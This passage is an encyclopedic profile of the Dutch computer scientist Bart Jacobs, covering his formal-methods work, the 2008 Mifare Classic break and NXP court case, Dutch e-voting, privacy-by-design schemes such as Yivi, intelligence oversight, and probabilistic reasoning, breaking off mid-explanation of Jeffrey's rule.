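# Bart Jacobs on digital risk, privacy and formal reasoning for safeguarded AI

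## From categorical logic to the public testing of security systems

Bart Jacobs (born 1963) is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of computer security, privacy and identity at Radboud University in Nijmegen. He studies the mathematics of computer programs and, in recent years, of probability. He also researches digital systems that ordinary people can hardly avoid, such as travel cards, passports and voting machines, and he criticises such systems in the press and advises government and parliament on them. In 2008 his group broke the security of the world's most widely used contactless smart card, and the manufacturer took him to court to try to stop publication of the details.

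Jacobs studied mathematics and philosophy in Nijmegen and received his doctorate in theoretical computer science there in 1991. According to his Academia Europaea member page, *Bart Jacobs*, he then spent a year at Cambridge, two at Utrecht and two at the Center for Mathematics and Computer Science in Amsterdam, and returned to Nijmegen in 1996. He has been a full professor since 2002. Radboud University's *Prof. B.P.F. Jacobs (Bart)* lists him as co-founder of iHub, an interdisciplinary institute on digitalisation and society, as initiator of the identity app Yivi (formerly IRMA), and as winner of the 2021 Stevin Prize, worth €2.5 million, which goes to researchers whose work has proved important to society. In *Bart Jacobs*, a profile in the university's magazine Vox, most colleagues share the prize jury's admiration for his independence. One anonymous colleague finds him too sure of himself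 and not open enough to other people's ideas.

He is not the Bart Jacobs of KU Leuven in Belgium, who also works on proving programs correct and develops a tool called VeriFast.

### Proofs about programs

Jacobs's early work belongs to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. For example, a payment card might be required never to let its balance fall below zero. A tester can try a few thousand sequences of payments and top-ups, but a formal proof covers every possible sequence. To construct the proof, one shows that the condition balance ≥ 0 holds when the card leaves the factory, and that any operation that starts with the condition true also ends with it true. It follows that no sequence of operations, however long, can break the condition. The guarantee covers only the stated condition, so a proof about balances does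 not rule out a thief copying the whole card.

Much of his theoretical work uses category theory, which studies processes by how they connect and compose. A category has objects and arrows between them, which can be read as kinds of data and the processes that turn one kind into another. If f goes from A to B and g goes from B to C, then doing f and then g is a composite process from A to C. Composition has to be associative, so that grouping makes no difference, and every object needs an arrow to itself that does nothing. Functions, programs and logical proofs all obey these few rules, so a theorem about arrows in general holds for each of them.

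Jacobs's book *Categorical Logic and Type Theory* (1999) applies this to logic. A type theory sorts expressions into types, such as numbers or lists of numbers, and rules out combinations that make no sense. The book's central concept is the fibration, which links each type to the statements one can make about things of that type and gives a rule for how a statement changes when one expression replaces another. Many different logics can then be described as instances of this one structure.

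His work on coalgebra, the mathematics of systems with hidden state, is closer to machines. In a simple case, a coalgebra is a function that takes a state and returns an output the user can see, along with the next state for each input the user might choose. The user never sees the state, so two states count as equivalent if no series of inputs would produce different outputs. Objects in the programming language Java fit this description well because their data is private and outside code uses them through a fixed set of operations. Jacobs and his students went on to verify Java programs by translating them into the language of proof software. Programs for smart cards, written in a cut-down version of Java, were a natural target because they are short, protect money or identity, and are hard to recall once millions of people carry them.

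Work on smart cards led the group from correctness to security, which concerns how a card behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. In *Crossing Borders* (2006), Jacobs and four co-authors examined the first European passports with a contactless chip. The chip gives its data only to a reader that has the right key, but the reader derives that key from data printed in the passport, such as the document number and date of birth. They argued that these data are predictable enough to make the key far easier to guess than a random key of the same length.

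### The Mifare Classic

The rule that Jacobs's group applied to such systems, which the Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, is that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the keys is public. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, the group's project page, contrasts this with "security by obscurity", or relying on a secret design. An owner can replace a leaked key but cannot make a leaked design secret again in the copies already sold. Publishing the design also gives independent experts a chance to find mistakes before attackers do. Secrecy does give attackers more work, however, because they must first figure out the design. It may also have looked like an easy way to add protection to the chips of the early 1990s, which had little room for computation.

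The Mifare Classic, a contactless card with a small memory made by the chip maker NXP (formerly Philips Semiconductors), tested the rule on a very large scale. Card and reader identify each other using a shared secret key and a cipher called CRYPTO1, whose workings NXP kept as a trade secret. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008), the group's own paper, cites NXP's figures of about 200 million cards in use, some 85% of the contactless market. Offices, airports and military bases used them for access control. London's Oyster card contained one, as did the OV-chipkaart, which was then being introduced across Dutch public transport.

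Two German researchers, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, made the first breach in December 2007. They had sliced the chip, photographed its layers and reconstructed part of the cipher, though they held some details back. The Nijmegen group instead studied only the communication between cards and readers. By March 2008 it had recovered the whole cipher and found weaknesses in both the cipher and the identification procedure. Garcia and colleagues report that an ordinary computer could recover a secret key in less than a second. An attacker could then clone a card, or restore a spent travel card to an earlier balance.

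On Friday 7 March the group opened a secured door with a cloned card, and Jacobs telephoned the president of the university's board. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), the group's press release of 12 March, describes the warnings that followed. The government was told that Friday because national security might be at stake, and on Saturday experts from the intelligence service came to Nijmegen and confirmed that the attack worked. NXP was told on Sunday, and Trans Link Systems, the company behind the OV-chipkaart, on Monday. On Wednesday the interior minister informed Parliament, and the group announced the flaw publicly without the technical details, which were to follow at a scientific conference in October. NXP had hoped to keep the matter entirely secret. Wouter Teepe, then a postdoc in the group, told Vox that Jacobs had explained to the intelligence service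 that this would fail because the people who knew were students, who spend time in cafés with their friends.

NXP offered to cooperate under a non-disclosure agreement. Jacobs refused to sign, partly because it could have kept him from speaking to members of Parliament. When the paper was accepted in June, the company demanded its withdrawal. According to the trade magazine Computable, the university proposed arbitration on the publication date, but NXP declined. In July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem for an injunction against both the university and Jacobs personally.

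NXP had a better case than its reputation in this affair suggests. A software company that learns of a flaw can send out a correction within weeks, but NXP could not do that for plastic cards in people's wallets and readers bolted to walls. The security consultant Kenneth van Wyk told Computerworld that replacing a chip already deployed by the millions is extremely costly. Some customers would need months and others years, so a delay of half a year, generous for software, was short for hardware. In the meantime, the customers and whoever relied on their locked doors would be exposed, though none of them had designed the chip. DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) quotes Fred Rausch, an NXP director, as saying that the company wanted to prevent cloning on a large scale. The March announcement had also already provided much of the benefit of disclosure, because building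 managers knew that they should post a guard and did not need the mathematics of the cipher to do so.

The university replied that a ban would protect companies that sell faulty products and give the public a false sense of security. Other researchers were also close to the same findings. In EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, Nohl doubted that anyone believed a court could stop reverse engineering techniques from being published.

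On 18 July the judge ruled for the university. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on freedom of expression, permits a restriction only for a pressing social need that the party seeking it has convincingly demonstrated. The judge found that NXP had not convincingly shown that publication would create security risks in the short term. The judge also gave weight to the value of scientific publication in a democratic society and to the public's interest in learning about the defects so that it could act on them. Radboud University (2008) reported that day that the judge had also found that the researchers acted with due care. Computable's *Krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) quotes the judge's finding that NXP's loss came from making and selling a defective chip, for which NXP itself was responsible. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with the ruling, and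 in *Hacking Mifare Transport Cards* (2008) he called the idea that secrecy supports security "inherently flawed".

These were summary proceedings, with a hearing behind closed doors, and NXP did not appeal, so no court ever weighed full evidence on how dangerous publication would be. Later events favoured each side on a different point. The "immense damages" that NXP had predicted did not appear in public transport. By early 2014 the Dutch system was detecting and blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was well below the level of the old paper tickets. The evidence for buildings is thinner, because an intruder with a perfect clone shows up in the records as the card's owner.

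NXP was right that replacing the cards would be slow, but even the delay it had wanted, until 2010, would have been far too short. The government made Trans Link Systems draw up a migration plan, but the OV-chipkaart moved first to a revised Mifare Classic, which had better random numbers but the same weak cipher. As late as 2024 Teuwen, in *MIFARE Classic*, described the cards as widely used and still vulnerable.

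Publishing the design would not by itself have made the chip safe. Its keys were only 48 bits long, and the research institute TNO estimated that advanced equipment could try every possible key in about nine hours. But the key length was public knowledge before 2007, as the Dutch factsheet *Kwetsbaarheden Mifare Classic chips in toegangspassen* notes, so any buyer could have taken it into account. The much worse defects were in the part of the design that was kept secret from buyers, which is the best argument the case offers for Kerckhoffs's rule. Jacobs's group acted on this lesson by announcing work on a successor to the travel card, with strong cryptography, open source code and no central record of journeys.

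### Voting and the right to check

A smart card needs scrutiny from experts, but Jacobs asks more of an election, because the losers have to accept the result and most of them are not experts. Jacobs and Pieters (2009) explain in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* that the difficulty is making a voting system verifiable while keeping votes secret. A bank can settle a dispute by looking up who did what, but an election office must not be able to look up how someone voted, since anyone who could do that could also buy votes or punish voters. So if software records a vote wrongly, there may be no other record to check it against. With paper ballots, voters see their ballot go into the box, and observers can watch the count.

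The Dutch machines gave voters no substitute for this. From 1994 the government promoted electronic voting, mostly on machines made by Nedap, and municipalities liked the speed. The source code and test reports were secret, and a single institute, TNO, did the testing. The official requirements had fourteen sections but left largely unspecified how to verify the count. Officials could compare votes per candidate with votes per party and with the total, but all these figures came from the same machine, so a program that moved votes from one party to another before storing them would have passed this check.

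In 2006 a pressure group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp obtained some Nedap machines and showed on national television that anyone with access to the inside could swap the program chips. To demonstrate that the machines were computers, the group programmed one to play chess. It also found that radio signals from the display could reveal a vote to a nearby listener.

The interior ministry answered that, apart from the radio problem, the security was acceptable. It argued that existing safeguards were sufficient to prevent fraud and that small numbers of votes have little effect under proportional representation, unlike in a district system, where a handful can decide a seat. The argument about small numbers holds for stray errors and for a fraudster with one machine, but not for a fault or manipulation in software that runs on thousands of machines. The minister also had the machines sealed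 and their chips replaced with ones that could not be reprogrammed. Jacobs and Pieters call the new chips "a questionable solution", and although seals keep out strangers, voters still had to take the manufacturer's own program on trust.

The first machines to be suspended, however, were suspended over ballot secrecy rather than verifiability. Three weeks before the November 2006 election, the minister suspended a rival touch-screen model, used in Amsterdam and elsewhere, because its radio signals were so strong that someone outside the polling station might reconstruct the whole screen. The election law required a secret ballot but had no equally firm requirement that people be able to check the count.

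Two commissions followed, and both strongly criticised the government's management of the technology, according to *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports elections abroad. Jacobs sat on the commission that considered future voting, led by the former minister Frits Korthals Altes. In September 2007 it recommended a compromise in which a computer would only print the voter's choice, the voter would read the paper and put it in a ballot box, and a scanner would count the papers. Anyone who doubted the scanner could count them by hand. Jacobs then chaired the technical group that studied the radio problem. The compromise failed there because a shielded prototype weighed almost 100 kilograms and testing thousands of printers one by one looked unworkable. In May 2008 the government chose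 paper voting, and Parliament rejected a remaining plan to let poll workers enter the paper votes into a counting machine. The German constitutional court reached a similar position in March 2009, when it ruled the use of Nedap machines in Germany unconstitutional because ordinary citizens could not verify the result.

Supporters of internet voting had a stronger reply to the demand for checking, because the Dutch system RIES met much of it. RIES was built for the elections of regional water boards. Before the vote, it published a table with a coded fingerprint of every possible vote by every anonymous voter, and afterwards it published the votes received. Voters could look up their own votes, and anyone could use the published data to recount the election. In 2004 some 120,000 people voted this way. Nijmegen researchers, whose group evaluated voting systems several times and was sometimes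 paid for it, recounted the results and confirmed them. But the organisers generated the voters' secret keys, and voters had to trust them to destroy the keys. If the organisers kept them, they could vote in other people's names. Because voters could look up their votes, they could also prove to a buyer how they had voted. When the water boards wanted to use RIES again in 2008, an outside evaluation found further security problems, and the online election was cancelled.

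Jacobs and Pieters explain the speed of the reversal with a distinction from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People have confidence in a thing when they do not consider alternatives, and they trust it when they have compared the risks and chosen it. The Dutch had confidence in their machines for over a decade, but once campaigners presented paper as a real alternative, confidence was no longer enough and the public did not come to trust the machines. Duenas-Cid (2024), in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*, puts more weight on the setting, including whether public administration can keep the technology secure, and argues that building trust and managing distrust require different strategies.

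A later update to cyberwar.nl's *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015) records that in June 2016 the lower house voted down a bill from the liberal party VVD for an experiment with ballot printers and scanners. The proposed system was much like the 2007 design and would still have left paper ballots to recount. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, still listed e-voting as abandoned for all Dutch elections when it last reviewed its entry, in December 2023. Dutch citizens abroad can download a ballot but must return it by post.

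## Privacy by design and the limits of surveillance

Data minimisation means collecting and showing only the personal data that a task needs. EU privacy law pairs it with purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from collecting data for one purpose and using them for an unrelated one. Bits of Freedom (2026), a Dutch digital rights group, illustrates both principles with a breach at the national health screening programme. The laboratory involved held far more data than it needed, including the citizen service numbers of more than 700,000 people, and those data have now leaked.

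Secrecy restricts who may see data that already exist, and it fails when someone breaks in. Nobody can steal a number that the laboratory never stored. Consent shows only that a person agreed, and a customer who agrees to show a whole passport to buy wine still reveals much more than the shop needs. Jacobs applied the stricter test of necessity to his own data years ago. His first PhD student, Marieke Huisman, told Vox that he objected to having his date of birth on a railway card because it was clearly unnecessary there.

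### Proving that you are over 18

Jacobs's best-known application of the principle is the app IRMA, now called Yivi because a German company turned out to own the old name. The app holds attributes, which are single certified statements about a person, such as "over 18". Someone buying a bottle of wine can show that attribute without showing the others.

In a one-time setup at home, the buyer logs in to a municipal website with DigiD, the Dutch government's login system. The municipality looks the buyer up in the population register and sends the buyer's phone a set of attributes under one digital signature, including name, date of birth and "over 18: yes". The signature also covers a secret number, never seen by the municipality, that ties the attributes to this buyer's app.

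In the shop, the till displays a code containing a request for only one attribute, "over 18". The buyer scans the code, reads the request and approves it with a PIN. The phone then sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid municipal signature on a set of attributes in which "over 18" is "yes". The proof reveals nothing else. The shop checks it with the municipality's public key, which anyone can look up. The shop learns that a municipality has certified the user of this app as an adult, but not the buyer's name, address or date of birth.

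The municipality cannot track where the attribute is used, because the shop never contacts the municipality. With a "log in with Google" button, by contrast, Google takes part in every login. The phone also never shows the signature, only a fresh proof that it has one, so a shop and a municipality that later compared records would find nothing to match. For the same reason, the shop cannot tell from the proof whether the buyer was there last week. A server that helps to check the PIN can detect when someone is using the app, but not in which shop or for which attribute.

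A buyer who uses a phone to prove only that they are an adult can still be identified by a camera above the till or the name on a bank card. A teenager who borrows a parent's phone and knows the PIN will also pass as an adult. The shop decides what information to ask for. Once buyers can show their name with a single tap, the shop can ask for it with almost no effort, and a buyer who refuses may not be able to buy the wine.

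The more common objection is that few places accept the app, as Vox reported in 2021. A shop gains little by accepting an app that hardly any customers have when it can check identity cards for free. In *De universiteiten in Nederland zijn op de rug gaan liggen*, an interview with Jacobs, ter Horst (2023) puts the number of users at more than 100,000, in a country of nearly 18 million people.

The idea behind Yivi has spread more widely than the app itself. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and it will oblige many public services, banks and large online platforms to accept one. Yivi has no such legal backing. Jacobs told ter Horst that the European wallets are really based on Yivi, though he knew only informally that it had served as inspiration. He was less pleased with the execution, saying that each country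 was building its own toy and that the Dutch government had decided to build its own version instead of supporting Yivi, which left companies unsure whether to adopt Yivi or wait for the ministry.

The European wallet also lets people show one attribute at a time, but its standard formats protect less against tracking by the issuer. They carry an ordinary signature, which the shop sees. A wallet can use each signed copy only once, so that two shops cannot use the signature to link their records of the same person. An issuer that kept a list of the signatures could still match them with a shop's records, whereas Yivi's proofs prevent such matching.

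### Pseudonyms and neighbourhood totals

Medical researchers need more than "over 18". They follow the same patient for years, so they need a stable label, but if every research group uses the same label, any two groups can merge their files. Polymorphic pseudonymisation, which Jacobs and the cryptographer Eric Verheul developed with colleagues, gives each group a different one. The method represents the patient by an element P of a mathematical group in which powers are easy to compute and hard to undo. Research group A has a secret number a and knows the patient as Pᵃ, while group B knows the same patient as Pᵇ. Each label stays the same over the years, but neither research group can convert its own label into the other's or back into P. A central service can make the labels without seeing the patient's identity. It receives P in encrypted form, as the pair (gʳ, P·yʳ), where g and y are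 public and r is random. Raising both parts to the power a gives (gʳᵃ, Pᵃ·yʳᵃ), which is a correct encryption of Pᵃ. A further step changes the key so that only group A can decrypt the result. *Publications of Bart Jacobs* lists a 2021 paper on the method's use in a large study of Parkinson's disease. The method hides only the label, so a rare diagnosis or a DNA sequence can still identify a patient.

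Some tasks don't require individual data. To detect leaks or theft, a grid company has to compare the electricity entering a neighbourhood with the total that the homes there use. In a scheme by Flavio Garcia and Jacobs, each smart meter splits its reading into random shares that add up to the true figure, keeps one share and sends the others, encrypted, to its neighbours' meters. If three homes use 5, 3 and 8 units, the first might split 5 into 9, −6 and 2, the second 3 into −4, 1 and 6, and the third 8 into 4, 6 and −2. Each meter adds the share it kept to those it received, and the three meters report 9, 1 and 6. These add up to the correct total of 16, but none of them is a household's consumption.

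PubHubs, the social network that Jacobs is developing with the media scholar José van Dijck, uses separate pseudonyms so that communities can hold members accountable without knowing their names. It consists of loosely linked communities, and a member has a different pseudonym in each. A community can keep someone out by blocking their pseudonym, because making a new account does not produce a new one. Jacobs contrasted this with Facebook, which in his view regards moderation as a failure. PubHubs faces the same obstacle as Yivi, however, because people join a social network mainly for the people already there.

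### Patient records and the corona app

Jacobs supported building a national electronic patient record. The government's plan left files with family doctors and pharmacists and added a national switching point through which other care providers could retrieve them. Its defenders argued that doctors on weekend shifts would make fewer dangerous mistakes if they could see the medicines and allergies of patients they didn't know. Opponents feared that too many people would have access. Jacobs worked on that problem in a December 2008 report for the health ministry on how patients should identify themselves to see their own records.

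The Senate rejected the plan in 2011. In May 2023 Jacobs told ter Horst that he regretted this, because the alternative to a public system was a private one over which the public would lose all control. He said hospitals had ended up with systems that do not work together. The care providers' association took over the switching point after the vote, which fits his prediction, although it had to ask patients for permission first. His argument for the public record depends more on who controls the data than on how little the system collects.

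He was much more critical of the next plan, a personal health environment in which patients keep their records in a digital safe. Politicians presented this as autonomy, and it also has practical appeal for someone with a chronic illness who sees five specialists at three hospitals. Jacobs responded with the example of a traveller who is told to open the safe by an American or Chinese border official. An individual can hardly refuse, he said, but a hospital would reject the same request from China. The example shows why consent is a weak protection when one party has far more power than the other. Apps like Yivi have the same limit, since the border official can ask for every attribute on the phone.

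CoronaMelder, the Dutch contact-tracing app of 2020, was much closer to pure data minimisation. Phones broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every few minutes and stored the codes they received from nearby phones. People who tested positive could release the codes their phone had sent, and other phones checked these against the codes they had stored. No central list recorded who had met whom. The health ministry argued that the app could warn people sooner than contact tracers could, and could reach people a patient could not name, such as strangers on a train.

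On 7 April 2020 Jacobs published a column titled "Back outside with an app". His publication list also includes a joint declaration from the next day that called for protecting both health and rights. Three years later he told ter Horst that people had endlessly debated whether the app was useful, but had talked much less about how it worked. He pointed out that it was open source and ran on servers in the Netherlands. But its usefulness deserved the attention, because any data collected by an app that nobody needs is too much. Researchers had trouble measuring how many infections the warnings prevented because there was no central list. The app also relied on functions that Apple and Google had built into their phones, so open code did not give the state full control.

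### Oversight of the intelligence services

Data minimisation is harder to apply to intelligence work, because a service looking for unknown spies does not know beforehand whose data it needs. The Netherlands has a general intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Under a 2017 law, a three-member board called the TIB must approve their use of powers such as hacking and interception. The board's decision is binding, as former member Bert Hubert explains in *On my resignation as regulator of the Dutch intelligence and security services*. A second body, the CTIVD, supervises what the services then do.

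*Stalemates in Dutch intelligence oversight* (Jacobs, 2023), an article of 27 June written with the legal scholar Rowin Jansen, describes the effort to improve the intelligence services' digital capabilities as derailed. Jacobs had taken part in the official 2020 review of the 2017 law and sat on the CTIVD's board of experts. *Voorgenomen wijzigingen in de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017* (Jacobs and Jansen, 2024), a factsheet for parliament, sets out the diagnosis and the remedy in full.

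They trace much of the trouble to the awkward way oversight is divided between the TIB and the CTIVD. The TIB can stop an operation before it starts, but it knows only what the services tell it. The CTIVD has access to everything and everyone, but in most cases cannot intervene when it finds something unlawful. The law also requires the services to be as targeted as possible, and the TIB has to judge this in advance. But a cable tap is by definition untargeted at first and becomes more targeted as the service filters the data. CTIVD (2022) describes one such clash, when the services wanted to intercept all available channels on certain cable routes and the TIB found this unlawful. Some six years after the law took effect, the services had barely used their power to tap cables.

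Hacking raises the same problem, because a hacker can see only the outermost layer of a target's security beforehand. Jacobs and Jansen think lawmakers were too unwilling to accept messiness in a field that is messy by definition.

Jacobs and Jansen proposed shifting the emphasis of oversight from before an operation to during and after it. The TIB's work would go to a separate department of the CTIVD, and the merged body could halt operations and force the services to delete data. The services could appeal to a court, because a supervisor should not have the final say on both what the law means and how it applies. Complaints from citizens would go to the National Ombudsman. Jacobs and Jansen saw no need for wider powers, since the services did not seem to lack any essential ones.

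The intelligence services had asked for more freedom to act. about:intel's *The Dutch Temporary Cyber Act*, which introduces the debate that included the June article, says they complained about the targeting rule for cables and a lack of speed caused by the oversight system. The temporary act relaxed prior review for investigations of countries that mount cyberattacks. In the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, the government justified the act by citing massive digital threats, notably from Russia. Attackers change servers quickly, so a service that has to wait for new permission each time will lose track of them.

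Jacobs largely accepted this. According to Computable, he called the approach sensible in 2023 and mentioned the invasion of Ukraine and the danger that China would try to steal secrets from the chip machine maker ASML. A year earlier, he had reservations about the draft. In *Reactie Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD*, Jacobs and Jansen (2022) told the ministers that the draft's scope was open-ended, since it also covered attacks that the services could not yet attribute to any country. They objected to keeping the appeal rulings entirely secret and suggested adding an independent privacy advocate to the procedure, as in Sweden.

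Hubert had resigned from the TIB over the same bill. He complained that the debate never covered the powers themselves, including what the services would collect, how long they would keep it and with whom they would share it. In *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law* he argues that the act vastly expands interception at internet exchanges, where traffic from many networks comes together. Jacobs answered that the services got no new powers, only better rules for existing ones. That is fair on paper, but it makes a big difference to a person whose messages pass through a cable whether the services could rarely use a power or use it routinely.

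The titles of two articles by Jacobs, "Select before you Collect" (2005) and "Select while you collect" (2016), suggest how far his position moved. The second article is about the bill that became the 2017 law. The 2024 factsheet still starts from data minimisation but ties it to concrete assignments, such as reporting on a given subject or protecting a given piece of infrastructure. The services may process only the data necessary for the assignment, and they often can't establish what is necessary until the work is under way.

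AI makes this arrangement harder to sustain. Jacobs and Jansen expected the new law to focus on AI, especially the automated analysis of bulk data, meaning large collections that are mostly about people of no interest to the services. They want staff with access to the protected store to be able to train software there, including on data about people who are not targets, because software trained only on suspects' data cannot learn to tell suspects apart from everyone else. The software's results could then justify taking someone's data out of the store for investigation. A necessity test gives innocent people little protection, since the training needs their data. The remaining protections are restricted access to the store and real-time supervision.

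Recent experience gives reason to doubt that those will be enough. Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026) summarises a CTIVD report on bulk data, which found that the services gave too many people access to too much data, kept it too long and used it for purposes the rules do not allow. The CTIVD could discover this because it looks inside the services, which supports Jacobs and Jansen's view of where oversight works best. But it had found such faults before, so it also needs the power to order deletion that Jacobs and Jansen recommended.

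In August 2026 the cabinet published a draft law that would merge oversight of the intelligence services into a single body able to halt operations, as they had also proposed. The powers it would grant go well beyond their factsheet. *Dutch spy agencies to get more powers against foreign enemies* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that the services could designate a foreign service as an adversary and then pursue anyone they think works for it without prior permission. Defence minister Dilan Yesilgöz said that by the time permission to follow a hacker arrives, "they have already gone". *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that CTIVD chairman Hugo Hillenaar objects that, if a university collaborates with a designated organisation, nobody would separately assess whether investigating one of the university's employees is necessary. It also reports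 that the services could analyse a bulk dataset with AI before a decision is made on whether their staff may see it.

### Foreign suppliers, public data and AI

Jacobs has also studied the history of intelligence services. His 2020 article was the first to reveal Maximator, a secret alliance in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had worked together since the 1970s to intercept and decipher foreign messages. German intelligence and the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold deliberately weakened cipher machines to governments that could not see who controlled it. German intelligence told its Maximator partners about the weaknesses.

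Jacobs sees a similar dependence in his own government's use of American technology companies. In de Volkskrant of 21 September 2022, he argued that the state should not unthinkingly hand its valuable data to Google and Amazon, after the cabinet had allowed ministries to use commercial cloud services. Supporters of such services can point to Ukraine, which moved government data to American clouds that year to protect it from Russian missiles. Foreign storage may be safer for a country that mainly fears an attack on its own data centres.

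In earlier newspaper pieces, Jacobs applied the argument to citizens. In April 2017 he argued in Trouw that there is no freedom without privacy. That June, in a Trouw essay called "Your money or your data!", he and the philosopher Marcel Becker compared the trade in personal data to a robbery. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, he urged better protection of the country's "digital table silver" against eavesdropping. In March 2007 he and Wouter Teepe wrote in de Volkskrant that it was odd that a voting advice website knew everything about its users, which prompted the Dutch privacy regulator to open an investigation.

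Jacobs told ter Horst that flows of data determine the balance of power in society, and he doubted that more than one or two members of parliament understood this. He wants governments to require open source when they buy software for public purposes. He also accused Dutch universities of giving in to big technology companies, whereas he said half of the universities in Germany and France use the open source platform Nextcloud.

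His most direct remarks on chatbots, in the same interview, concern forgery and responsibility and do not address whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Because anyone can now fabricate texts and videos, Jacobs wants people and institutions to digitally sign what they publish. When a message tells residents to close their windows and doors, they should be able to check that it came from the police. Scientists who sign a paper are liable for it, and should state in the methods section if they used ChatGPT. He had no faith in using one AI to detect another's fakes, since by then "you are already too late", and dismissed the idea that ChatGPT could police itself.

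A platform could partly meet the objection about timing by checking videos before publishing them. Signatures show who signed a message, but not whether it is true. People could also lose their anonymity if every signature carried a name. Jacobs's attributes can avoid this by letting someone in an online patient group sign as a doctor without giving a name.

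## Updating beliefs on uncertain evidence

Much of Jacobs's recent theoretical work is about the mathematics of judging how likely something is to be true when the evidence may be uncertain. In his book in progress, *Structured Probabilistic Reasoning*, he aims to give probability theory a language as exact as the ones computer scientists use for programs. A draft is on his website, and *A Fresh Look at Bivariate Binomial Distributions* still listed the book as "in preparation" in December 2025.

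In *The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning*, Jacobs and Zanasi (2020) treat a probability distribution as a state and an uncertain process as a program that changes it. They can then build large processes by composing small ones in sequence or side by side, as programmers do with programs. The usual notation Pr(E), for the probability of an event E, doesn't specify the distribution. This is harmless while the distribution stays fixed, but learning changes it, and Pr(E) alone cannot express that E has become more likely. The notation Pr(B | A) also makes conditioning look as if it creates a new event, "B given A", when it really changes the distribution.

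### Distributions, channels and updating

A distribution ω gives each possible outcome x a probability ω(x), and these probabilities add up to one. A channel c gives, for each input x, a distribution over outputs, and c(x)(y) is the probability of output y when the input is x. A medical test is a channel from a person's health to a test result. Pushing ω forward through c produces a prediction τ:

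τ(y) = sum over x of ω(x) · c(x)(y)

The prediction is also a distribution, so it can go into another channel, such as a clerk who sometimes types the result into the wrong field. The test followed by the clerk is itself a channel, from health to database entries. Working through a long chain of uncertain steps one at a time therefore gives the same answer as treating the whole chain as one channel.

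Evidence is a function p that gives each x a number between 0 and 1, for how well x fits the observation. The average of these numbers, weighted by ω, is the expected match M, which Jacobs calls validity. Updating multiplies each probability by its fit and divides by M so that the total is one again:

M = sum over x of ω(x) · p(x)

ω′(x) = ω(x) · p(x) / M

Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, illustrates belief updating with a pump that pushes a litre of water per second through three pipes, which carry 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the flow. If someone closes the middle pipe and the pump keeps up its rate, the other two still carry water in the proportion 3 to 1, so their shares become 3/4 and 1/4. A closed pipe corresponds to hard evidence, which rules out an outcome. Soft evidence corresponds to partly open taps on the pipes. If the taps are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2 open, the original shares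 become 12/19, 4/19 and 3/19.

### Two games with three doors

*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) turns these operations into a small programming language. A program draws values at random, and later values may depend on earlier ones. An OBSERVE line deletes every case that conflicts with an observation, and a final step rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

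In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The player picks the middle door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens the left door to show a goat and lets the player switch to the right one. The program first puts the car behind each door with probability 1/3. In its next line, the host must open the right door if the car is on the left, and the left door if the car is on the right. If the car is in the middle, the host opens each of the other two doors with probability 1/2. Observing that the host opened the left door leaves two cases, a car in the middle with weight 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 and a car on the right with weight 1/3. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives a probability of 2/3 that the car is behind the right door, so the player should switch.

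In the "Monty Fall" variant, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes open the left door, which happens to have no car behind it. The observation now rules out only a car on the left. The middle and the right keep equal weights of 1/3, so switching makes no difference. In both games the player sees an open left door and a goat, but the programs differ in how the host came to open the door, which a story in ordinary language can easily leave out. Rosenthal, who formulated the variant, suggested that people who rejected the answer 2/3 may have had the accidental version in mind. Two people who disagree about the answer could settle the dispute by comparing their programs and finding the line that differs.

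Another puzzle is harder to settle this way. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. A single child would be born in one of two ports, chosen at random, while two children would be born in different ports. A child in port A wonders how likely they are to be the sailor's only child. The answer is 1/3 if the program includes a line observing that port A has a child, and 1/2 if it does not. Di Lavore and colleagues include the line and present the puzzle as equivalent to Sleeping Beauty, a philosophical problem in which a woman is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss. Someone who answers 1/2 to Sleeping Beauty can accept the calculation but deny that the two puzzles are equivalent.

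### Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule

Two established rules for updating beliefs on soft evidence about a test result are named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, compares them using the example of a disease that affects 1% of people. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it was positive.

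Pearl's rule treats the 80% as a likelihood. The glimpse fits a positive result to degree q = 0.8 and a negative one to degree 0.2. The rule carries these numbers back through the channel, to find how well each state of health fits the glimpse, and then updates as usual:

p(x) = sum over y of c(x)(y) · q(y)

ω′(x) = ω(x) · p(x) / M

1. With the disease, the fit is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74.
2. Without it, the fit is 0.05 · 0.8 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.23.
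3. The expected match is M = 0.01 · 0.74 + 0.99 · 0.23 = 0.2351.
4. The new probability of disease is 0.0074 / 0.2351, or about 3.1%.

Jeffrey's rule treats the 80% as the new probability ρ that the result was positive. It works out what one would believe after a certain positive and after a certain negative, and averages the two:

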